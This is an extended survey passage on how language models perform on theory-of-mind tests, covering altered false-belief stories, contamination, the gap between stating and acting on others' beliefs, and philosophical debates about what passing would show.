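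In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers varied which food was in the container and which was on the label, and GPT-3.5 (March 2023) and GPT-4 (June 2023) answered every version of each story 20 times.

| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
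|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| It is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| It is transparent and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |
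| Anna reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining transparency made no difference. Both models did better when the story said Anna looked at the container, but they still scored below chance. GPT-4 improved greatly only when the story also said she recognised the contents, and this edit helped in 13 of the 14 stories.

Pi and colleagues added the last two versions to test other explanations for the jump to 90%. If more words between the label and the question had been enough, GPT-4 should also have done well when Anna recognises what the label says. If any mention of mental activity had been enough, "visualises" should have worked as well as "recognises". The label version is an imperfect test because it draws attention back to the word "jam", which may be why GPT-4 did worse on it than when Anna merely looked.

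According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, these errors come mostly from gaps in a model's knowledge of the world rather than an inability to represent beliefs. A model trained only on text has never looked through a plastic bag, so it may not connect transparency with what a person sees. The results partly support this explanation, since GPT-4 could answer correctly once it had been told what Anna recognised. Its difficulty therefore came earlier, in an everyday inference that the story left unstated.

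But telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside the container did not help, so the inference it missed was from what Anna could see to what she would know, not simply one about plastic. Pi and colleagues argue that this inference is a crucial part of theory of mind as well as common sense. CogToM's See-Know Task tests a similar inference, and GPT-5.1 did poorly on it.

Pi and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 was not relying only on resemblance to published tests, because the edited stories were no more like those tests than the unedited ones. That seems right, but 90% is less impressive than it sounds because once the story says that Anna recognises the contents, the model only has to recall them and ignore the label.

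### Reasoning models and new alterations

The GPT models in these studies answered without first writing out any reasoning. In January 2026, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn reported tests of four models that do reason first (*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*): OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off.

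All the models scored almost perfectly on the classic tests that van Duijn's group had given to children and earlier models in 2023. Every model got full marks on the first-order Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on the second-order ones. On the Strange Stories, the few errors involved sarcasm and double bluff. In one story, a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere just before his father walks in and remarks on how clean it is. Claude and Grok-3-mini included sarcasm as a possible explanation but answered that the father had not noticed the mess.

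Newer models might have trained on Ullman's published stories, so de Haan and colleagues wrote a new one for each of his eight alterations. They report scores for every story except the one about the person who moves the object. Each story has two questions, and an answer earns half a point if it is nearly right or if the model later corrects it. The first column of scores covers the transparent box with a label, the unreadable label, both kinds of trusted testimony, and the label the character wrote himself.

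| Model | Five alterations (out of 10) | Transparent containers (out of 2) | "On" instead of "in" (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, no reasoning | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in the first column are a large improvement on GPT-3.5, which got nearly all of Ullman's versions wrong. Some of the remaining errors may be due to flawed questions. In the new story about an unreadable label, Jake is driving to Leiden and sees a road sign that he cannot read. GPT-5 got no credit for its answer about which way he will turn, but nothing in the story determines the direction. R1 lost half a point on another story because it treated the statement it was supposed to judge, that Jake is delighted, as part of the story.

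Both alterations that the models failed involve a flower. In one, Adu puts the flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves for school. Lin moves it to an aquarium and goes out, and then Adu comes back. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on top of a chest and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Since the flower is in plain view both times, the expected answers are the aquarium and the suitcase, but the models mostly chose the bag and the chest.

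De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes are obvious only to someone who can picture the room. A model has to work out in several steps that a flower on a suitcase is visible from the door. The shoe-box story offers some support for this. Its text states outright that "you can see what is inside", and Claude, R1 and GPT-5 got full marks on it when they reasoned first.

The expected answers may also be too strict. Neither flower story says that Adu looks around, a detail that Ullman included in his version with the cat on the box. Both say that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and both ask where he "will look for" the flower, which may suggest that he hasn't spotted it yet. De Haan and colleagues did not give the stories to people, but some people would probably choose the chest too, given how many of Ullman's alterations people failed in the study by Strachan and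 colleagues. Until someone measures how many people do, these two failures are weak evidence that models differ from people.

### Robustness or a new kind of reasoning

De Haan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement since 2023 to models becoming more capable in general. In their results, Claude scored 7 out of 10 even without reasoning, which supports this. They think that training models to reason helps them find the right answer more reliably when the wording is odd, but doesn't give them a new way of thinking about minds. They draw on earlier research which found that such training mainly helps a model find answers it could already reach with enough attempts.

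In one example, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. With its reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", it changed its answer to toys and explained that Jake had just put them there. Claude therefore had what it needed to answer correctly. But the follow-up question may also have hinted that the first answer was wrong, since Claude's reply began by saying the researchers were right to question it.

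Reasoning models also do better on tests that give credit only when a model answers every question in a set correctly. On FANToM, o1-preview did this for 44% of sets, compared with 11% for GPT-4o. De Haan and colleagues reprint another result from the same earlier study, on a reworded version of ToMi, that is harder to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models are more robust. In this result, "effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering.

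| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on false-belief questions and much worse on true-belief ones, while its average stayed the same. It seems to have become more inclined to assume that a character is mistaken, the habit Ullman's alterations were designed to expose. But o1's true-belief score rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort.

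The same habit could explain the errors about the flower. In its reasoning about the suitcase, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look where he had left the flower. De Haan and colleagues don't think this shows that Claude was matching a pattern, because recognising one famous test wouldn't explain its success on other kinds of test. A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer. Still, a model may reason well about many stories but go wrong when one looks familiar.

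The study used one story per alteration, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations. The newest model tested, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### When the alterations become training data

Models may also have improved because they trained on the alterations. Ullman anticipated this and declined to provide a large set of altered stories or a program to generate them, because developers could train a model on the examples until it passed, and no one would learn how it did so. In a footnote, he apologised for probably having made things harder for future researchers anyway.

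His stories have since spread. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reprints a version of the transparent-bag story and explains what GPT-3.5 got wrong. A model trained on that page could learn the right answer and the reason for it. Published copies of the stories could hardly have helped the GPT-4 of March 2023, because its training text came mostly from before September 2021, but they could have helped the models of 2025.

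New stories like those by de Haan and colleagues rule out memorised wording, but a model could still have learned Ullman's alterations, for instance that transparent containers reverse the answer. The results fit this explanation only partly, because Ullman published all of the alterations at the same time, and a model that had learned them all should also have passed the stories about the aquarium and the suitcase.

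Contamination is hard to measure from outside the company that trained the model. Shapira and colleagues tried with Social IQa, which has a second set of test questions that its makers keep secret. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised the public test questions, they should have done worse on the secret ones. The researchers compared 11 samples of 100 questions from each set and found no significant difference. They called the result inconclusive because the models could still have learned from Social IQa's published training questions, which are very similar to both sets.

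Contamination does not guarantee a high score. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included some test questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. GPT-4 still got only 43% right on the BIG-bench questions about what John knows and Ann thinks.

A better test would also include details that seem to change the answer but leave the character's belief false. For example, Sam might find the transparent bag in a dark room and feel a raised "chocolate" label. A model that has learned that transparent containers reverse the answer would answer "popcorn", while one that accounts for what Sam can perceive would answer "chocolate".

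## Tests in which the model must act on what others believe

Someone who realises that a colleague never received an email will usually forward it. Psychologists who ask people what another person believes can therefore assume that those people would also act on their answers. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that this assumption is not safe for language models, and that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they rely on it.

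These tests separate literal from functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to state correctly what another agent thinks or will do, which questions about false-belief stories test. Functional theory of mind is the ability to choose one's own actions well in light of what the other agent thinks or will do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two abilities the "knowing-doing gap".

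### A partner who always plays rock

In the simplest experiment by Riemer and colleagues, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best strategy is to play paper in every round. The researchers measure functional theory of mind by the average regret, which is the number of points per round that a model loses by not playing the best strategy:

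regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, r*ₜ is what the best strategy would earn in round t, and rₜ is what the model earned. If a model plays all three moves equally often, it wins a third of the rounds, ties a third and loses a third. It averages 0 points, so its regret is 1.

The researchers also had each model predict the partner's next move, and calculated the regret the model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its prediction. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that keeps a table of past moves and results.

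| Player | Predictions correct | Actual regret | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat (2023) | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (2023) | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B (2025) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's move almost perfectly but played about as well as someone choosing at random. Choosing among the three moves with equal probability is safe against a clever opponent, who cannot exploit it, but it gives up the chance to beat a predictable one.

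By contrast, the last model, a smaller one trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, played slightly better than the simple program but predicted poorly. It did not play well against a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves depend on what the model did before. Against that partner, its regret was 0.91, and only 39% of its predictions were correct.

These results support the claim that neither ability guarantees the other, but they don't make functional scores a better measure of whether a model understands minds. The simple program did well without representing anyone's beliefs, and a partner that always plays rock has no beliefs worth tracking. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define theory of mind by what an agent can do, whether or not it has an explicit model of its partner. That definition is useful for deciding whether to let a model act on its own, but it doesn't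 explain how the model succeeds.

### Three questions about one story

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked for the same gap in everyday stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
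- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The second and third answers depend on the first. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. The dataset has 1,147 two-sentence stories about hidden information, including flaws in second-hand goods and the contents of locked phones. Language models wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human checkers approved.

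A 2026 version of the paper includes newer models such as GPT-5. Guessing would give 50% on each question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

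GPT-4o almost always answered correctly that the character was unaware of the problem, but called her behaviour unreasonable about 85% of the time, as if she had known. Newer models did not improve steadily. GPT-5 did worse on the last two questions than o1-preview, which came out almost a year earlier.

Prompting GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score on predicting behaviour only to 62.8%, partly because its reasoning did not always account for what the character knew. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would call animal control to stay safe, although nothing suggests that the neighbour knows about the snake.

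Including the model's own answer to the awareness question in the prompt worked better. With this reminder, GPT-4o predicted behaviour correctly 82.8% of the time and judged it correctly 42.2% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 96.9% and 84.1%. Claude could therefore use the information about awareness once the prompt drew attention to it, but GPT-4o still had trouble judging behaviour.

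The awareness scores may overstate the models' ability. Every story is about someone who doesn't know something, so "no" is always the right answer. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on these questions, while a version three times its size scored 62.1%. Some of the high scores could come from a tendency to answer "no". True-belief controls, such as a story in which Mary has already opened the can, would help to show how many. The last question is also ambiguous, because "reasonable" could mean sensible given what Mary knew or sensible given the facts. Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three questions more consistently than models did, which suggests that most people take the intended meaning. Neither problem affects the question about what Mary will do, on which GPT-4o scored no better than chance.

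The size of the gap also depends on how researchers run the test. Saxena and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement, while Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for the same model. When Saxena and colleagues added an answered question from the same group of stories to the prompt, Llama's behaviour score rose to 66.0% but its judgement score fell to 14.0%.

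### Choosing whom to help

An earlier experiment found a similar gap with a different kind of question. *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) turned about 500 ToMi stories into a task called Thinking for Doing. In one story, Owen leaves after seeing a suit in a cupboard, and Nathan moves it to a basket. The new version adds that both men plan to use the suit soon, and the model must choose whom to help by giving information. The right choice is Owen, because Nathan already knows where the suit is.

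In mid-2023, GPT-4 answered 93% of the original ToMi questions correctly, but chose the right person only 50% of the time when it had to act on what others believed. The larger version of PaLM 2 scored 87% on the first test and 30% on the second. GPT-3.5 scored 74% and 15%, and the latter is below the 26% expected from guessing.

The human score of 90% is roughly the share of stories on which at least 19 of 20 people agreed, not an ordinary average. At least 17 agreed on every story, so the average person must have chosen the majority's answer about 94% of the time or more. The gap between GPT-4 and people was therefore slightly wider than the published scores suggest.

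Zhou and colleagues then gave the models different hints to find out which step was difficult. Stating that both containers were in the same room made little difference. Stating that Owen would look in the cupboard helped a great deal, and so did stating that the useful information was about an object's location. This last hint doesn't reveal what anyone believes, so the models' main difficulty seems to have been recognising which belief mattered when no question pointed to it.

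GPT-4's score rose from 50% to 71% when it was prompted to predict what problems each character would face and then consider which action would help. This fits the same explanation, though GPT-4 still scored well below humans.

### Persuading someone by asking the right questions

All of these stories give the model the information it needs, but in a conversation it may have to find out what the other person knows and wants. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a persuasion game called MindGames.

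Two players, a persuader and a target, discuss three proposals. The persuader knows all the effects of each proposal, while the target knows only some. The persuader wins if the target chooses the persuader's favourite. The persuader cannot lie but can decide which facts to reveal.

In one game, the persuader wants proposal A and the target initially prefers C. The target dislikes fast development and likes public trust. The persuader can win by revealing that A would slow development and C would speed it up. If the persuader also reveals that B would slow development and increase public trust, the target will choose B. The persuader therefore loses by revealing everything, and must know what the target values in order to choose which facts to reveal.

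The target is a program that always chooses the best proposal according to what it knows and truthfully answers questions about what it knows or wants. The persuader can see this information from the start in the "revealed" condition but has to ask for it in the "hidden" condition. Moore and colleagues tested 124 people and five models, with about 200 games for each group or model in each condition.

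| Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | about 18% | 78% |

o1-preview was far better than people at working out which facts to reveal when it was told the target's knowledge and preferences. But it did worse than people when it had to ask for that information, and not clearly better than the 10% used as a generous estimate of chance.

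The transcripts help explain why. People asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, but no model did so in more than 23%. o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. Revealing too much can make the game impossible to win.

Moore and colleagues also tried changing the instructions for the hidden condition. Telling o1-preview that it might want to ask about the target's preferences didn't improve its results, but it won 80% of games when it had to choose on every turn between revealing a fact and asking a question. It could use the answers well once asking was an explicit option. As in Thinking for Doing, it had trouble recognising what it needed to consider. Each variant had only 20 games, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

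The human score shows that people can do better than o1-preview under the same instructions, but not that most people are good at the game. Many participants never won, while others won every time. The researchers suspect that some had trouble understanding the instructions, which require players to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information. That would also explain why people did no better when they could see the target's preferences.

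### Creating beliefs by moving people and objects

People can also influence beliefs without saying anything, by controlling what others see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual false-belief task to test whether models can do this. The model receives a list of beliefs and has to act so that the characters end up holding them, rather than reading a story and reporting what a character thinks.

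Suppose the goal is for Liam to think that a coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model can send Liam into the kitchen while the machine is there, send him out, and then have the machine moved to the lobby. If Ava must also know that Liam is mistaken, she has to see him in the kitchen with the machine, stay after he leaves, and see the machine being moved. The hardest tasks combine three such goals, so a step that achieves one goal can undo another.

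The study tested six models on 600 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to do better than the human participants. The researchers also turned each task into ordinary questions about a story in which the goals had already been met. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The table gives results for the 440 tasks that included a false belief.

| Model | Answered all the questions | Created the beliefs |
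|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

Three of the models were much better at answering questions than at acting, but GPT-5 was about equally good at both. It often succeeded on different tasks in the two versions. In 74 cases it created the right beliefs but got a question wrong, and in 62 it did the reverse. One possible reason is that a model can choose a simple way to reach the goal when it acts, whereas the questions are about a fixed story that may be more complicated. Another, suggested by Slater and colleagues, is that developers increasingly train models to act as agents.

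GPT-5's success doesn't show that models have overcome the weakness found in MindGames, because the characters in this task always do as the model tells them and the model never has to ask what anyone knows. The comparison with people is approximate because the forty people used a click-and-drag display after passing two simple practice tasks, while the models worked from text. The goals had the same structure in each setting, such as a hotel or a military base, but GPT-5's results varied more between settings than people's did.

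### Two players who must pick the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) pairs a model with another copy of itself, whereas the partner in rock, paper, scissors has no beliefs to consider and the target in MindGames is a simple program. In the game, called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, the two copies see the same four words and must choose the same one without communicating. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without discussion because each expects the others to find it obvious.

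In one round, the first player is a tailor, the second is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what each player knows about the other.

**Both know.** Each player knows the other's profession, and both know this. "Fabric" suits only the tailor and "scalpel" only the surgeon, so neither player has a reason to prefer either word. "Stitches" suits both, so both should choose it. A model can get this right just by looking for the word related to both jobs.

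**Only the tailor knows.** The tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, and both know this. The surgeon has no reason to choose "fabric" or to look for something the two jobs share. "Scalpel" is a sensible choice because the surgeon knows that the partner knows the surgeon's job. The tailor can work this out and should choose "scalpel" too, even though "fabric" and "stitches" are closer to a tailor's work.

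**Neither knows.** Each player knows only their own profession, and both know this. The tailor may think of "fabric" first, but the partner has no reason to choose it. The expected answer is "bicycle", the one word unrelated to either job.

In July 2026, Rocca and colleagues reported results for 14 models. Each model played ten scenarios in all three conditions with three prompts, for a total of 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions. When neither player knew the other's profession, it struggled unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew.

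Most of the other models, which were smaller, had trouble in every condition. Even when both players knew each other's jobs, most of these models failed to agree on the expected word in more than half of their games. When only one player knew, they usually succeeded in 20–30% of games, mostly because the player with more information did not account for what the other didn't know. When neither knew, they almost always failed with the general prompts and succeeded in 10–30% of games with the more specific one. Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word about 6% of the time (1/4 × 1/4).

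The expected answers are less certain when neither player knows the other's job. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list might guess that the partner is a surgeon, and a surgeon who sees "fabric" might guess that the partner is a tailor. Both could then reasonably choose "stitches". Nobody has given the game to people, so it is unclear how many would choose "bicycle". This uncertainty can't excuse most of the failures, though, because at least one player usually chose the word for its own job.

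According to Rocca and colleagues, the models often confused what they knew with what their partner knew. In many other games, they described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose badly, another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. Gemini 3.1 Pro made these judgements about the models' written reasoning, and the researchers have not yet measured how well it agrees with human judges. It also wrote the scenarios, which could have helped its own score. The main results are more dependable than these explanations because checking whether two words match doesn't require a judge.

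Everyday social situations seldom have a single right answer. SOTOPIA, a 2024 test, simulates them by having models play characters with private goals, such as two people negotiating a price. GPT-4 rates the conversations on qualities such as how well each character achieved its goal. Playing out these situations is more realistic than choosing among four words, but a high rating partly reflects GPT-4's preferences, and a model can get one by being polite and fluent. Moore and colleagues also point out that such situations are not clearly tied to theory of mind, since a character may reach its goal without either one working out what the other believes.

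### Planning and following instructions

A model can fail any of these tasks for reasons unrelated to other minds, such as forgetting an instruction or planning badly. Riemer and colleagues found direct evidence of this in their own games when they told Llama 3 70B which move its partner was about to make, so that it had nothing to predict. Its regret in rock, paper, scissors was still 0.24, three times that of the simple program. Riemer and colleagues think it had difficulty using a long prompt containing past rounds and rules about points. Some of the gap they attribute to functional theory of mind therefore comes from a more general problem with making decisions.

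Models also fail when they misread instructions. In the word game, some tried to be original although they had not been asked to, and originality makes agreement less likely.

The same objection is weaker for MindGames. In the revealed condition, the persuader must select the right facts under the same rules, and o1-preview won 78% of those games. General trouble with the rules or with choosing facts therefore can't explain its much lower score in the hidden condition. The hidden condition does add a step, since the persuader has to gather information before using it. Whether that step counts as planning or as theory of mind depends partly on definitions, because knowing to ask about someone's preferences is part of understanding other people.

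In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the other causes of failure before testing any models. Their benchmark has 300 tasks in a simulated house, where two or more agents have access to different rooms, hold different private information and can send only a few messages. In one task, only one agent knows which cabinet an object belongs on, and it tells its partner after the partner has put the object on the wrong one.

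The researchers accepted a task only if agents completed it with all the private information revealed. Without this step, 51% of the tasks would have been physically impossible. Later failures are therefore unlikely to come from not being able to open a fridge or find a room. The tasks still require some planning, because an agent with private information also has to decide whom to tell, and when, before its messages run out.

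After each attempt, the agents answered questions about what the others knew. The table gives average scores for four of the seven models on a standard set of tasks and a harder set.

| Model | Standard: task done | Standard: questions right | Hard: task done | Hard: questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
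| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

The paper's main claim is that on the hard set all seven models scored 0% on tasks while averaging 45% on questions. The 0% counts only tasks that a model completed in all three attempts, whereas the 45% is an average over single attempts. The gap on the hard set is still large when both scores are averages. On the standard set, however, both Gemini models were better at completing tasks than at answering questions about what their partners knew.

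The way the researchers built the hard set probably contributed to the gap. A program wrote new tasks based mostly on examples that GPT-5.4 and two other models had failed. This made the tasks harder but not the questions, which every model answered better on the hard set than on the standard set. The results show that a model can report what its partners know and still coordinate badly, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which tasks the researchers choose.

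Juneja and colleagues also read 40 failures and attributed 37 to mistakes about who knew what or who needed to know it. In one, an agent with a single important fact to pass on first messaged someone it couldn't reach, then sent the wrong fact to someone it could. The agent may have misunderstood what its partner needed, or overlooked a rule about who can receive messages. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built from failures in teams of AI agents, similarly distinguishes between failures that may come from not considering what a partner knows and faults in the team's rules or software tools, which don't involve the agent's beliefs.

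## Arguments over what passing or failing would show

When Kosinski first posted his results in February 2023, he argued, in Ullman's paraphrase, that readers must either accept the standard tests as valid and concede that language models now have theory of mind, or deny this and re-examine, and perhaps scrap, tests that psychologists have used on children for decades. Kosinski preferred the first option.

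Kosinski is more cautious in his final paper. He accepts that models probably completed some stories by recalling similar ones, and others by luck or through patterns in the wording. He then asks what would follow if GPT-4 solved some by tracking the characters' beliefs, and leaves readers to decide whether that would count as theory of mind.

### The mirror-test robot

Hu and colleagues argue that we don't have to accept either of Kosinski's options. They use the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. A child who reaches for her own forehead instead of the mirror presumably recognises herself. If an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, the robot also passes. By Kosinski's reasoning, either the robot recognises itself or the test never showed that children do.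 Neither conclusion follows, because the fact that the robot uses this rule is no reason to think that children use it too.

A model can be compared with people by two standards. Behaviour matching means giving the same answers as people, and computation matching means reaching those answers by the same kind of process. If a person sees an action and infers mental state M by process f, and a model infers M′ by process f′, the first standard requires M = M′ and the second requires f = f′. For example, a table of memorised products can match people's answers to every multiplication it lists without multiplying.

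Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about language models comes from confusing two questions: whether a model gives the same answers as people, and whether it reaches them by the same process. Researchers who credit models with theory of mind mostly report matching answers, while those who deny it mostly use altered stories to argue that the process is different. Both groups can be right, because a model could match people's answers by a different process.

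Ullman makes a similar point about a recording that plays "have a nice day" whenever a sensor detects someone. Ignoring the recording isn't rude, though ignoring a person who said the same words would be. People judge minds partly by what they know of how the behaviour was produced. Children hear far less language than a model trains on, and there is reason to think their minds are built differently, so a test that gives good evidence about a child can give weak evidence about a model.

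This shows that the choice isn't forced, but it doesn't show that language models are like the robot. The robot would fail if the dot were blue. Kosinski's controls and swapped stories were meant to catch rules that simple, and GPT-4 passed most of them. Kosinski also reports that when the prompt was only about what Sam would see in the bag, GPT-4 added that she was surprised because the contents didn't match the label. A shallow rule becomes less plausible as a model handles a wider range of stories, and more plausible each time a small change to a story makes the model fail.

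Computation matching may also be too strict a standard. A computer processor multiplies in binary, even though hardly anyone does so by hand. The table of products lacks a general method, but that method need not be a human one. Kosinski compares the possibility of a nonhuman method to wings, which insects, birds and mammals developed independently. Hu and colleagues prefer the computation standard but don't say which account of the human process is right, so researchers have no agreed process to compare a model with. It is easier to test whether a model's method works on cases unlike those it was trained on.

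The second option is also less drastic than it sounds. In 2000, long before any model passed a false-belief task, Bloom and German urged psychologists to abandon the task as a test of theory of mind.

Some philosophers would reject the first option whatever a model scored. In John Searle's Chinese Room, an English speaker who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. People outside may think the person understands them, and Searle concludes that a computer, which also only follows instructions, understands nothing. Kosinski replies by imagining a Chinese speaker's brain in which a tiny room of this kind replaces each neuron and does what the neuron did. None of the people in these rooms understands Chinese, but he thinks the whole brain still would. On this view, theory of mind must appear somewhere between a single room and the full replica, and he asks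 whether language models have reached that point.

At most, the argument shows that parts that only follow rules can make up a mind. It can't show where a particular model falls on the scale, because a network can be very large and still be organised unlike a brain. It also doesn't refute Ullman, who accepts that machines could in principle have any human mental ability and doubts only that GPT-3.5 had theory of mind.

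### Does predicting text require modelling minds?

Kosinski argues that language models might acquire theory of mind from training on text, without anyone designing it. Text is full of characters who believe, want and misunderstand things. To understand "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a reader has to keep two people's beliefs apart from how Akasha really feels. A model that could do this would predict such text better. Language and theory of mind are also correlated in people, and those who grow up with very little language acquire theory of mind late.

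Some sceptics about test scores take this argument seriously. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) attributes models' success on false-belief tests mostly to those tests appearing in training data, but it also considers general rebuttals too quick, because some aspects of theory of mind can emerge as children learn language. Keller and Eisenmann reject the common argument that a model trained on a goal as simple as predicting words can only memorise patterns. They think this argument rests on misconceptions about what optimisation can produce.

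Even if theory of mind would help a model predict text, it doesn't follow that prediction requires it. Training favours anything that improves predictions. If "people look where they left things" is right for nearly every story in the training text, learning why it is right would improve the model's predictions only slightly.

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind*, Sap and three co-authors gave reasons to expect text-trained models to fall short. Most training text at the time was articles, books and web pages written for strangers who didn't share the writer's situation. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know already, including much of everyday social life. The text also records the writer's words but not the purpose behind them or the alternatives the writer rejected. If someone asks where Taylor lives and hears "Somewhere in the U.S.", the vague answer suggests the speaker doesn't know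 or doesn't want to say. A listener works this out by considering what the speaker could have said instead, but a model that learns to predict the next word is given only what was said.

Conversation also gives speakers feedback, such as a puzzled look that makes them rephrase, whereas text doesn't show whether anyone understood it. Finally, most texts follow one main character and say less about other people's minds.

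The last reason fits the finding that GPT-3 did better on questions about the main character. In an appendix added in March 2023, Sap and his co-authors found that GPT-4 still did 7 points worse on Social IQa's questions about other characters.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives the first reason some support. It tested 41 open-weight models on the 192 passages about moved objects that an earlier study had given to GPT-3 and to people. Models leaned more towards the object's old location when the last sentence began "John thinks" rather than "John looks for". People did too, by about as much as the typical model. One explanation is that "John thinks the book is in the box" weakly implies that it isn't there. People seldom write that someone thinks something when it is plainly true, so a model could learn this link from text alone.

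What the character had seen, however, changed people's answers much more than any model's. So in this sample, training on text was enough for models to learn the association with "thinks" but not to match people's sensitivity to what someone knows.

### Model size and later training

*Neural Theory-of-Mind* also concluded that making models larger was probably not the most effective way to give them social intelligence. The zero-shot scores on 400 Social IQa questions in the 2023 appendix are an early check of this claim. The researchers either compared the probabilities of the three answers or asked the model to answer with a letter.

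| Model | Training after pretraining | Compared probabilities | Asked for a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 45% | About chance |
| text-davinci-002 | Following instructions | 53% | About chance |
| text-davinci-003 | People's judgements of replies | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | The same, adapted for chat | Not available | 67% |
| GPT-4 | Not fully disclosed | Not available | 79% |

The first three models are versions of GPT-3, so the rise from 45% to 55% probably came more from later training than from size. The last column partly measures whether a model can handle the letter format. GPT-4's lead could come from size, later training or contamination. Contamination is possible because Social IQa is part of BIG-bench, and GPT-4 had trained on some of BIG-bench's questions.

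The same paper contains evidence that larger-scale pretraining can help a good deal. Google's PaLM, which had no instruction tuning, scored 73% on Social IQa with at most five worked examples, while GPT-3 had reached 55% with 35 examples. But PaLM differed from GPT-3 in its training text as well as its size.

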